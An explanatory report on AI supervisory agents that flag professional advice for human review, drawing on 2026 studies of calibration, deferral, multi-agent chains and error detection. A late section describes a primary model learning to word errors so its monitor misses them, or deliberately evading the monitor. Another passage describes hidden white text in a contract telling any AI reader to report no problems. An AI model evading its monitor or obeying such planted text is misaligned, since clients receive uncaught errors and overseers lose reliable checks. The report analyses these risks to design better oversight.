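*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) tested whether LLMs can tell when to ask for more information and when to hand over to a clinician. Three LLMs were shown a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of the evidence on each of 50 synthetic patients. Each time, they could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, the models did not all choose the same action. With all the evidence revealed, Gemini gave a diagnosis 92% of the time, while Qwen asked for more evidence in half of the cases, although none was left. Switching models could therefore change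 the workload of a clinic's doctors even if the instructions stayed the same.

### Why the LLM should not set the threshold

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how reliable a prediction had to be before each of eight LLMs would act on it alone. The models made predictions about loan approvals, hotel cancellations, toxic comments and film preferences. Each prompt included how often such predictions were right, and the model then chose whether to act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted escalation rate stayed above half even at 100% accuracy.

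Telling the models the costs helped only some of them. When the prompt said that an error cost four times as much as escalating, the right policy was to escalate when accuracy was below 75%. Qwen3.5-9B followed this policy in 63.9% of cases, compared with 62.0% when it wasn't told the costs. With extended reasoning as well, it reached 78.8%, and GPT-5-mini reached 87.1%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen to write out the cost calculation, and it chose correctly in essentially every test where the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

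It makes sense to ask the LLM only for a probability and have ordinary code compare it with the threshold. Code can do this without error, and the firm can change the threshold without retraining anything. Getting a reliable probability from the LLM is harder.

### Can anyone use the agent's probabilities?

An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often answers are actually harmful. For example, about 2% of the answers it rates as 2% likely to be harmful should be harmful. The referral rule depends on calibration. If the agent estimates a 0.3% chance of harm when the true figure is 1%, the system releases the answer even though its risk is twice the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, under their cost model, the expected cost grows with the size of any constant bias, whether the estimates are too high or too low.

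The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the LLM for one. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026), a preregistered study of 11 LLMs, none newer than 2025, found that the models were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. Overconfidence was worst on hard tasks. On the hardest version of a task about predicting a person's age at death, the models' stated confidence was 34.2%, while their true chance of being right was 9.6%. On easy tasks they tended to be underconfident. In the test closest to a supervisory agent's work, the models judged answers that the researchers had supplied, about half of them false, and were again overconfident.

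Newer models do somewhat better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 LLMs on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five of the 15 models scored worse than random guessing, which means they were overconfident. The Brier score is not a pure measure of calibration, because it also rewards a model for knowing more answers.

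Even the good results are not precise enough for the referral rule. With a threshold of 0.5%, the agent must distinguish a 99.7% chance that a conversation is sound from a 99% chance. On the age-at-death task, five of the six non-reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' study gave round numbers at least 99% of the time. A monitor that answers "95%" or "100%" can rank conversations roughly, but it cannot separate them at such a fine threshold. Small models, which a firm might want to run on its own server for confidentiality, are worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

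One finding favours a separate supervisory agent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight LLMs the same answers to test questions, presented as either the model's own reply or the user's. The models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. The effect came from the label alone, so a firm could get part of the benefit by showing the draft to the same model as somebody else's work. A different model might add more, since it may not have the same gaps in knowledge.

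The agent can also get a probability from other sources. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that LLMs' internal activity carries well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that their stated confidence barely reflects it. Only someone who runs the model can read that internal signal. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) instead derives confidence from the series of prompts its system learns, and uses it to flag uncertain prescriptions for a specialist. As the required confidence rose, the system's recommendations became more precise but covered fewer patients.

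A firm can correct the scores against its own records, whatever their source. If reviewers find that 30 of 200 answers with a score of 0.9 were harmful, then a score of 0.9 means a 15% risk of harm at that firm. This works well for high scores and badly near the threshold. Of 1,000 answers, about five will be harmful if the true risk is 0.5%, and about ten if it is 1%. Chance could easily hide that difference, so the firm would need to check many thousands of answers.

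The agent gets little feedback on the cases it doesn't refer, because reviewers mostly read the ones it does. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes how early luck can make a system overestimate the LLM's accuracy on one type of question. The system then stops referring that type and never receives the feedback that would correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the LLM's accuracy until enough expert answers have come in. A simpler precaution for a firm is to send reviewers a small random sample of unflagged conversations.

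### Ten thousand conversations

Many agents will only flag a conversation or not, without giving a usable probability. The firm can still work out the average risk among flagged and unflagged conversations. Suppose the agent from the earlier example has the same assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%, but only 1% of the 10,000 conversations contain a serious problem. Measured detection rates may be lower than assumed.

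| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags identify real problems, a positive predictive value of 15.4%, down from 27% when problems were twice as common. At six minutes each, the 585 reviews take 58.5 hours. If reviewers correct 80% of the real problems flagged, they stop 72 of the 100. They review another 18 without correcting them, and the agent never flags the remaining 10.

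More than five in six flags are false, and reviewers would probably complain. Reviewing the flags is still well worthwhile under the referral rule, because the reviews cost $11,700 and prevent $360,000 in losses. The unflagged conversations each carry a risk of about 0.1%, well below the 0.5% threshold. Reading them all would cost $188,300 and prevent about eight more problems, or $40,000 in losses.

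Improving the reviewers would protect more clients here than making the agent more sensitive. Raising the reviewers' correction rate from 80% to 90% would stop nine more problems, compared with four more from raising the agent's sensitivity from 90% to 95%. Better specificity would mostly save time. At 99% specificity, the agent would raise 189 flags, nearly half of them for real problems, and review would take 18.9 hours.

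### When there are only 30 hours

In thirty hours, reviewers can read 300 of the 585 flagged cases. How many real problems they find depends on which cases they read first. Suppose the agent can sort its flags into a high-risk group of 200 cases, 60 of which are real problems, and a lower-risk group of 385, 30 of which are.

| Order of reading | Real problems read | Corrected | Flagged but unread |
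|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 46 | 37 | 44 |
| High-risk group first | 68 | 54 | 22 |
| Perfect ranking | 90 | 72 | 0 |

Even a crude ranking prevents about half of the loss the shortage would otherwise cause. The ranking does not need calibrated probabilities as long as riskier cases tend to get higher scores, so an overconfident agent can still be useful.

Reviewers' time is best spent first on the cases with the largest *p* × *h* × *L* per minute of review, where *p* is the chance of a loss, *h* is the chance that review prevents it, and *L* is its size. If *h* is 80%, a six-minute review of a case with a 30% chance of a $1,000 loss saves an expected $40 a minute. A twelve-minute review of a case with a 4% chance of a $50,000 loss saves an expected $133 a minute, so that case should come first despite its lower risk. The ranking should also account for deadlines, since a correction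 that arrives after the filing date is worth nothing.

A shortage of reviewer hours also raises the effective threshold for referral, because each case under review keeps another one waiting. Saketos and colleagues' system compares the expected loss from an LLM error with the cost of a review plus the delay it adds for other cases, so it refers less as the queue grows. In their simulations with mathematics and medical exam questions, ignoring the queue worsened results whenever the experts could not keep up. Their model assumes that experts are always right. It also lets the LLM's answer stand when the queue is full, which is tolerable for exam questions but not for advice on a client's own case.

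A firm can use the same arithmetic to decide when to pay for more reviewers. In the example, about 8% of the lower-risk flags are real. One more hour of review costs $200, covers ten of these flags, and prevents about $3,100 in expected losses. A firm in this position has too few reviewers, and adjusting the agent's threshold would only hide the shortage.

Long hours may lower *h* as well. If a tired reviewer corrects 60% of harmful answers instead of 80%, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 0.67%, and each review is worth less. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most research on deferral assumes an expert's reliability never changes. Their method factors in the expert's recent results when deciding whether to send the next case. Staff turnover causes a similar problem, because systems trained on one group of experts adapt poorly to new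 ones (*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, 2025).

### Escalation through a chain of agents

In the approaches described so far, one agent makes one decision. Compliance departments often work in stages, with a junior employee clearing the easy cases and passing doubtful ones to risk or legal specialists. In *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows*, Joshi and Rudow (2026) copied this structure with LLM agents. A "worker" agent reads a chatbot's answer first. If it doesn't clear the answer, a triage agent passes the case to a risk agent or a legal agent. Every case is either labelled safe or unsafe, or sent to human review. Cases can only move forward, so none can circulate forever.

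Mathematically, this is a Markov decision process, in which each step depends only on the current state and the action taken there. The states are the agents and the three possible endings. Each agent labels the same answer one, three or five times, and a majority vote decides what happens next. Disagreement among the labels measures uncertainty, so the LLM doesn't have to rate its own confidence. However, a model can make the same mistake every time, so its labels can match and still be wrong.

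Joshi and Rudow tested the chain on 112 chatbot answers about suicide and self-harm, 44 of them unsafe, using GPT-5 for every agent. They ran each version five times and compared it with a single agent that reasoned step by step.

| Average per run | Single agent | Chain, 1 label | Chain, 3 labels | Chain, 5 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Sent to human review | 17.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
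| Unsafe answers labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safe answers labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Time in seconds | 17.7 | 12.3 | 42.1 | 83.6 |

The one-label chain's gain in accuracy over the single agent is smaller than it appears. The reported figures match the error counts only if every case sent to a human is counted as wrong, which penalises the single agent for referring cases. Among the cases each system decided itself, the single agent was right about 84% of the time and the one-label chain about 89%.

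Joshi and Rudow put the fall in human review at up to 85-fold, but this is not clearly a benefit. At $20 a review, the one-label chain saves about $340 per run, but it also lets through 0.8 more unsafe answers on average, which would cost $4,000 at $5,000 each. The error ranges overlap, so the increase could be chance, but 44 unsafe answers are too few to rule out a real increase. The chain does block fewer safe answers, which has some value for the people who asked for help.

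Many of the remaining mistakes came from close votes by the worker agent, such as three to two. Joshi and Rudow suggest that a stricter voting threshold would fix them, but they checked this only on cases that the system had got wrong, so nobody knows how many correct answers it would also send to a human. No human took part in the test, so it is unknown whether a reviewer would have correctly decided the 17 cases that the single agent referred.

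## How well do AI monitors detect professional errors?

To measure a monitor's sensitivity, researchers need advice whose errors experts have already found. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from medicine, where specialists have rated thousands of possible recommendations for harm. But much of this evidence comes from tests in which a second model rewrites or grades the advice rather than flagging it for a professional.

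### The errors to be found

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties and changed details that could identify a patient. For each case, specialists also picked ten small changes that should leave the advice the same, such as an extra item in the medical history, which added 1,000 variants.

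LLMs then suggested good and bad actions for each case, which the researchers merged into 4,249 options. Three physicians rated every option on a nine-point scale, which runs from actions that would cause severe harm if a doctor took them to actions that would cause severe harm if a doctor left them out. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

In the version revised in July 2026, AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In the first version, from December 2025, the 31 LLMs tested made severe errors in up to 22.2% of cases, and 76.6% of those errors were omissions.

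These figures do not measure how often patients were harmed. The cases were hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and the LLM grader was strict, often counting an omission when a model implied a step without stating it. Recommending nothing carried more potential harm than the advice of any LLM tested, so withholding every doubtful answer is not a safe policy.

A monitor with the 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assumed earlier would have a positive predictive value of about 35% on the safest system and 85% on the least safe. A vendor could therefore make a monitor look precise by testing it on an unsafe chatbot.

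### Why omissions are hard to detect

One NOHARM case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. One model proposed giving the next dose more slowly, with preventive drugs. A monitor can quote that proposal and object to it. A stronger answer recommended holding the dose, involving her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. If that answer had left out the referral, the rest of it would still have been sound, and a monitor would have had no faulty statement to quote.

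A monitor that checks each statement against a source would approve the shortened answer. To detect the omission, it has to solve the case itself and work out what a complete answer would contain. This requires roughly as much medical knowledge as the model it monitors has.

An expert-written list of what an answer should include makes errors much easier for an LLM to detect. The LLM that graded the NOHARM answers compared each one with options that physicians had rated. Its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between the physicians themselves was 0.78. LLMs can evidently find omissions when they have such a list, but in live use nobody has written one for the client's case.

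A firm could list what answers to its most common questions must include, such as the deadline in any answer about an appeal. For other questions, the monitor could write its own list before reading the draft. This might keep a fluent draft from narrowing what the monitor looks for, but the list would still be limited by the monitor's knowledge.

Omissions are also common when an AI agent takes actions instead of giving advice. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested live monitoring of agents that use software tools, in 580 scenarios in areas such as email, calendars and finance. A typical failure is creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. In the setup used to test monitoring, omitted steps made up 46% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's.

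The system runs three checks before the agent uses a tool. They look for missing or unsuitable details in the request, required steps that the agent skipped, and pointless or repeated steps. Because the checks run only when the agent proposes to use a tool, they would apparently not catch an agent that skips the last tool and goes straight to its answer. A supervisory agent for professional advice should therefore also run when the conversation ends.

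### What a second model corrects

Without the three checks, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the 580 scenarios. With them, it passed 30 of those 151 (19.9%). The checks wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had passed before (0.5%).

After a warning, the agent gets up to two chances to correct itself. If it fails, the system blocks the action and alerts a human, but the scenario presumably still counts as a failure. The checks may therefore have detected more than 20% of the problems. They may also have raised more than two false alarms, since an agent can receive a mistaken warning and still finish the task correctly. For these reasons, the figures can't be read as a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 99.5%.

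Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran all three checks, although Naik and colleagues call them rule-based. The model also helped write the scenarios and graded the results, so the checks and the grader could miss the same errors. However, people approved every scenario, and the grader agreed with human annotators on 56 of 60 sampled cases. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms in the benchmark.

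NOHARM comes closer to professional advice. In the first version, Wu and colleagues had one model answer a case and other models revise the answer to make it less harmful. The best chain began with Llama 4 Scout, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and then LiSA 1.0, a clinical system that searches medical references. On a safety score that gives more weight to severe harm, the five best three-model chains scored 8.0 percentage points higher than the five best single models.

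That comparison is biased toward the chains. Most of the 177 single models and combinations in the study were combinations, and the best five of a larger group tend to look better partly by luck.

The revised version, which tested three frontier models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reaches a more cautious conclusion. Adding a second model did not always help, and some combinations made the advice worse. The gains depended on putting a strong model last. For a given last model, revising another model's answer worked 2.6 percentage points better on average than revising its own, but the choice of last model mattered more.

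The 2.6 points refer to a score that combines how many of the necessary actions an answer covers with how many of its recommendations are appropriate. They do not measure a fall in the rate of harm. No physician took part in the chains, although the paper also includes a randomized trial of physicians working with an AI assistant.

A supervisory agent that is weaker than the model it monitors may introduce errors if it can rewrite the model's drafts. If it can only flag the drafts for review, its mistakes waste some of a professional's time, which is usually better.

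### Answering together

Several models can also produce one answer jointly. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) gave 100 written eye cases to three "councils" of four LLMs each. The models in each council answered separately, then ranked all the council's anonymized answers. A chair model used the answers and rankings to write a single answer.

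| Type of model | Harmful answers, average of single models | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open-source | 38.5% | 22.0% |

The councils also made fewer wrong diagnoses. The flagship council was right 95.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% for its members on average. But a clinic choosing a single model would pick the best one available, not an average one. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers about 9% of the time, compared with 16% for the fast council that included it. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker models can dilute a strong model's answer.

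Harmful answers whose only fault was an omission fell from about 14% of all answers with single models to 10% with councils, while those that included a harmful recommendation fell from about 17% to 6%. Omissions therefore made up a larger share of the councils' harmful answers, 60.4% compared with 44.5% for single models. One explanation Misaghi and colleagues offer for the smaller drop in omissions is that a deliberating group drifts towards what everyone agrees on and drops a relevant point that only one member raised.

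A council of models improves the primary model's answer but doesn't decide which cases a professional should see. Disagreements among its members could help with that decision. If three models recommend watching a patient and the fourth recommends surgery that day, the reviewer's file should include the fourth answer even if the chair rejects it.

### How LLM judges differ

LLMs also graded the councils' answers, and the measured rate of harm depended heavily on which LLM did the grading. Claude Opus 4.6 rated 22.5% of the flagship models' individual answers as harmful, while OpenAI's o4-mini, given the same answers and instructions, rated 33.2% as harmful. Both judges rated the councils better than their average member. The judges agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct (a kappa of 0.86) but less well on whether an answer was harmful (0.60), which is the question supervisory agents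 mostly face.

*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) examines such differences more closely, using answers graded after they were written. Ministral-14B, a fairly small LLM, was given 3,000 questions from medical exams and research abstracts. Five LLMs, including Ministral itself, scored its 2,849 non-empty answers for seven kinds of harm, from factual error to loss of privacy. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind of harm and flags an answer if any median reaches 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

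Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa's system flagged 13.4% of answers to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, 9.0% of answers to Indian entrance exam questions, and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. No physician checked the flags, so nobody can calculate sensitivity or specificity from them. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa suspect that one flagged answer they print as an example may be a false alarm. Their instructions also described scores of up to 0.5 as acceptable, so some flags reflect concerns the judges considered minor.

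The five judges scored harm very differently. Gemma 3's average score was more than twice Ministral's (0.158 against 0.072). Qwen2.5-Coder, an LLM built for programming, scored factual harm at 40% of the group's average but gave unusually high scores for psychological and economic harm. If a firm replaced one judge with another and kept the threshold at 0.4, its flag rate could change sharply even if the advice stayed the same.

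Ministral, the most lenient judge, had written all the answers. Its leniency fits a known bias of LLM judges towards their own work, but Ministral may also be a lenient scorer in general, and the study had no answers from other models for comparison. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa also report that Ministral separated flagged answers from low-harm ones better than any other judge. This test is partly circular because the group's median score determines which answers count as flagged, and Ministral's score matches that median more often than any other judge's.

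Taking the median score keeps one erratic judge from deciding the result, but it also overrules a judge that is right when the others are wrong. Nemotron scored privacy harm at 2.33 times the group's average, yet privacy led to a flag only once in the test, because three of the five judges must reach the threshold. A median makes sense for comparing chatbots, but a firm choosing cases to refer to a professional might do better to flag anything that one well-tested judge scores highly and accept more false alarms.

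### Do models make the same mistakes?

Critics object to using one LLM to supervise another because both would make the same mistakes. Suppose 500 of a model's 10,000 answers are wrong. A monitor that misses 20% of the errors lets 100 wrong answers through, while one that misses 60% lets 300 through. Either monitor is better than none, but the second misses three times as many errors, and a test on another model's errors might not reveal the difference.

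Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that in a group of ten LLM judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A correlation of 0 means that knowing one judge's errors doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that both are always wrong on the same cases. They estimate that the ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

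The standard formula for *n* equally correlated judges, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), gives the same result: 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, which is 4.8 here. A hundred such judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, so a firm gains little by adding more of them.

The correlation can also give a rough idea of how many errors a monitor would miss. Suppose the primary model and the monitor would each get a share *e* of cases wrong, and the monitor misses an error whenever it would have got the case wrong itself. Both are then wrong in a share *e*² + *re*(1 − *e*) of cases. Dividing by *e* gives the share of the primary model's errors that the monitor misses, *e* + *r*(1 − *e*). With *e* at 5%, the results are:

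| Correlation | Share of errors missed | Wrong answers released per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 25 |
| 0.21 | 25% | 125 |
| 0.58 | 60% | 300 |
| 1 | 100% | 500 |

At a correlation of 0.21, the monitor misses five times as many errors as it would if the models' errors were independent, but still catches three-quarters of all errors. Shared errors are therefore a good reason to distrust calculations that assume independence, but not to reject AI monitors altogether.

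The calculation is only a guide. Hossain and colleagues measured judges rather than a chatbot and its monitor, and the correlation could be higher on questions of law or medicine. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that a monitor that could solve the case always notices the draft's mistake. But it counts a miss even when the two models are wrong in different ways, and that disagreement might well lead to a flag.

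The overlap also seems to grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate overall or share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the similarity that high accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

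A strong monitor can be a better choice than a weak one even if its errors overlap more with the primary model's, because it makes fewer errors to begin with. This is consistent with the NOHARM finding that a strong model should come last. Suppose a weak monitor gets 20% of cases wrong and its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the primary model's. By the same reasoning, it misses 37% of the primary model's errors and disagrees with about 19% of sound answers, compared with 25% and 4% for the stronger, more similar monitor.

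### Making the monitor less similar

Using a model from another company is the easiest remedy, and the 2.6-point advantage of checking another model's work suggests that it helps a little. But different models can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with a decision model, another kind of AI judge, on grading against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, even when set to high effort.

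Some of those shared errors may not be blind spots. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists shared habits from training among the possible causes, but also disagreement among the human raters and unstated grading conventions. For example, if two lawyers disagree about whether a clause is enforceable, two AI judges may both depart from the official label without being wrong. Whatever the cause, confident agreement between two AI judges is weaker evidence than it appears.

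Retrieval, in which a model searches documents before it answers, can give the monitor information that neither it nor the model it checks learned in training. In the revised NOHARM results, several clinical tools that search medical references outperformed general frontier models. The best chain in the first version also ended with such a tool. These results support retrieval in a monitor only indirectly, because the tools wrote or revised advice rather than flagging it. Retrieval helps less if both models search the same library, since an outdated guideline would mislead them both.

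Fixed rules are the most independent check. A program that looks up a citation or calculates a filing date does not share an LLM's errors about the law. But it catches only errors that somebody anticipated, and few important omissions are that predictable. A sensible design would use fixed rules wherever they apply and a strong LLM from another developer, with its own sources, for the rest.

### Law, finance and psychotherapy

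The medical results apply better to some professions than to others, because the errors differ. In law, a monitor can find a false citation by searching a database, but to catch an unsupported claim it has to read the judgment cited. A missing defence is even harder to detect, because the monitor has to identify it without any cue from the draft.

A single sensitivity figure for legal errors could therefore mislead. Suppose that 70 of 100 errors are false citations and 30 are omissions, and that a monitor catches 99% of the false citations but only 30% of the omissions. Its overall sensitivity is 78%, yet it misses 21 of the 30 omissions. A lawyer would want to see the sensitivity for each type of error.

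In finance, Li and colleagues' test of scattered investment advice is closer to supervision than the medical councils are, because the LLM had to recognise non-compliant conversations. But another LLM supplied the labels, so shared errors could have inflated the detection rates. If both models overlooked the same kind of advice, it would not count as a miss.

In psychotherapy, a harmful pattern may matter more than any single reply. Grow Therapy's safety model checked clients' messages for signs of serious risk, while clinicians noticed that the coaching model kept taking the client's side. A high detection rate for suicidal statements would not reveal that fault. The guardrail agent in Vedadi and colleagues' medical system is similarly narrow, since it looks for individualized advice whether or not the advice is sound.

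### What lowers detection in use

A monitor that does well on short, tidy test cases may do worse with real clients. When given no examples, Li and colleagues' judge missed more of the scattered advice in longer conversations. Longer tasks also give the primary model more chances to fail. In Naik and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 82.3% on one-step tasks to 51.2% on tasks with seven interdependent steps. If a monitor led the model to correct 20% of its failures at both lengths, uncorrected failures would still rise from about 14% of tasks to 39%.

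Monitors may also miss errors that the primary model makes when a client presses for an answer. A client may tell the model that her lawyer has already approved a contract and that she only needs a yes or no, and the model may then give her one. A monitor that accepts her claim will find the short answer reasonable, although neither model can check what her lawyer said. Developers could instruct the monitor to treat such claims as unverified and to flag advice that changes under pressure without any new facts.

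Documents can also contain hidden instructions. A contract that a client uploads might include white text on a white page telling any AI that reads it to report no problems. If the monitor reads the contract too, the hidden text may lead both models to make the same error, for a reason unrelated to their training. Naik and colleagues included hidden instructions among their scenarios, but the 19.9% recovery rate covers all scenarios together, so it does not show how well the checks resist such instructions. A program that displays invisible text before either model reads the file would help with this trick.

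Updating a foundation model can change the kinds of errors its monitor needs to catch. On one platform in that benchmark, omitted steps made up 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures. The weaker DeepSeek-V3.2 more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a step, and omissions made up only 39% of its failures. In NOHARM, by contrast, omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in weaker models. A firm can't safely predict how an update will shift the errors, so the monitor's sensitivity measured on the old model may not hold for the new one. The different standards of the five medical judges suggest that updating the monitor can also change its sensitivity.

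Training the primary model on the monitor's verdicts is risky because it can reduce flags without reducing the errors the monitor misses. Suppose the model makes 500 errors in 10,000 answers, and the monitor flags 400 of them. The firm then trains the model to avoid flags, which eliminates 300 of the 400 errors the monitor can detect. The monitor now flags 100 errors and still misses 100, so its sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 50%. The professional has much less to correct, and the service looks four times safer if judged by flags, but the same 100 undetected errors still go out.

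A monitor detects fewer errors if the model learns to word them in ways the monitor overlooks. This can happen without intent to deceive, because training rewards an undetected error as much as a correct answer. A model that deliberately evaded its monitor would lower detection further.

Wu and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with their own benchmark. They trained a small medical model on the 30% of cases they had released, and it scored almost perfectly on those cases but clearly worse on the private ones. A firm can similarly protect itself by keeping some expert-checked cases and a second monitor out of training. If the first monitor's flags fall but the second's do not, the primary model has probably learned to avoid the first monitor's flags instead of giving better advice.

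## What happened when physicians oversaw AI consultations?

Detecting an error helps a patient only if the professional who receives the case corrects it. Two studies tested this step with AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. In one, a simulation published in July 2025, physicians reviewed each consultation after it ended. In the other, at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025, physicians watched the chats live.

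### Three agents and a review screen

The simulation used g-AMIE ("guardrailed AMIE"), the chatbot that is allowed to take a patient's history but not to give advice on the patient's case. Vedadi and colleagues built it from three agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The dialogue agent interviews the patient about the main complaint, past illnesses, medication and family history until it can list possible diagnoses, then asks questions that would help tell them apart. At the end, it sums up what the patient has said, asks whether anything is missing and explains that a physician will read the transcript.

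That closing question can bring out an important symptom. One simulated patient, a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain, had twice vomited something that looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of internal bleeding. g-AMIE had not asked about blood, and she mentioned the vomit only when it asked whether it had missed anything. A human clinician who interviewed the same simulated patient asked about blood directly.

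The guardrail agent may rewrite a reply up to three times to remove individualized advice, a limit that keeps the patient from waiting too long. Vedadi and colleagues thought that telling the dialogue agent to avoid advice was not enough, because worried patients press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. The guardrail agent's instructions define individualized advice and include 11 examples from 100 older AMIE conversations, which three medical students had labelled turn by turn.

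On the remaining turns, the model behind the guardrail agent was right 95.96% of the time. The conversations averaged about 13 turns, so if its mistakes were independent, it would misjudge at least one turn in roughly 40% of conversations. Some of those mistakes would only cause needless rewrites of sound replies. But overall accuracy doesn't show how much advice the model missed, which is what a clinic would want to know. The labels were also uncertain, since agreement among the three students was 80%. Vedadi and colleagues based the final labels on the two who agreed most.

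The third agent writes a clinical note in the SOAP format that many doctors use: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and test results), assessment (likely diagnoses) and plan. It summarizes the facts first, works out the assessment and plan from them, and then drafts a message to the patient.

Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen reviewers use to check all this. In hour-long interviews, the researchers asked them to think of the AI as a resident, a doctor in training, who checks in by text before finishing a visit. The physicians wanted an editable note in SOAP format and the full transcript. The finished screen shows the transcript beside the note and the draft message, both of which the reviewer can edit.

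### Sixty simulated patients

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases with known diagnoses. They chose conditions that were somewhat harder than average so that oversight could make a difference. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner (NP) or physician assistant (PA). NPs and PAs diagnose and treat patients, often with some physician supervision. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, then write a note and a message to the patient.

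The reviewers were 20 primary care physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the conversation, the note before and after editing, and the reviewer's decision. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), Google's own summary of the study, adds that the actors, reviewers and raters did not know who had taken the history. They may have been able to guess, since g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the clinicians'.

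| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individualized advice in the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Raters judged the whole process poor or very poor | 20% | 25% | 35% |

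g-AMIE withheld advice about as reliably as the NPs and PAs, whose lead amounts to one consultation in 60. The physicians did worse, perhaps because they are used to giving advice whenever they see fit. One of them ended a chat about epilepsy medication in pregnancy by announcing blood tests that no reviewer had yet approved. Raters found advice that was definitely individualized in 15% of the physicians' consultations, 5% of the NPs' and PAs', and none of g-AMIE's. g-AMIE's doubtful cases included a remark that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. Only one rater judged each consultation, so a stricter or more lenient rater could have moved these figures.

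The diagnostic result is impressive, although Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that g-AMIE runs on, graded the top diagnoses against the answer key, which could have biased the grading. But checking for a match with a known diagnosis leaves less room for bias than judging quality, and the physicians who rated the diagnoses also preferred g-AMIE's. Its full list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 91.7% of cases.

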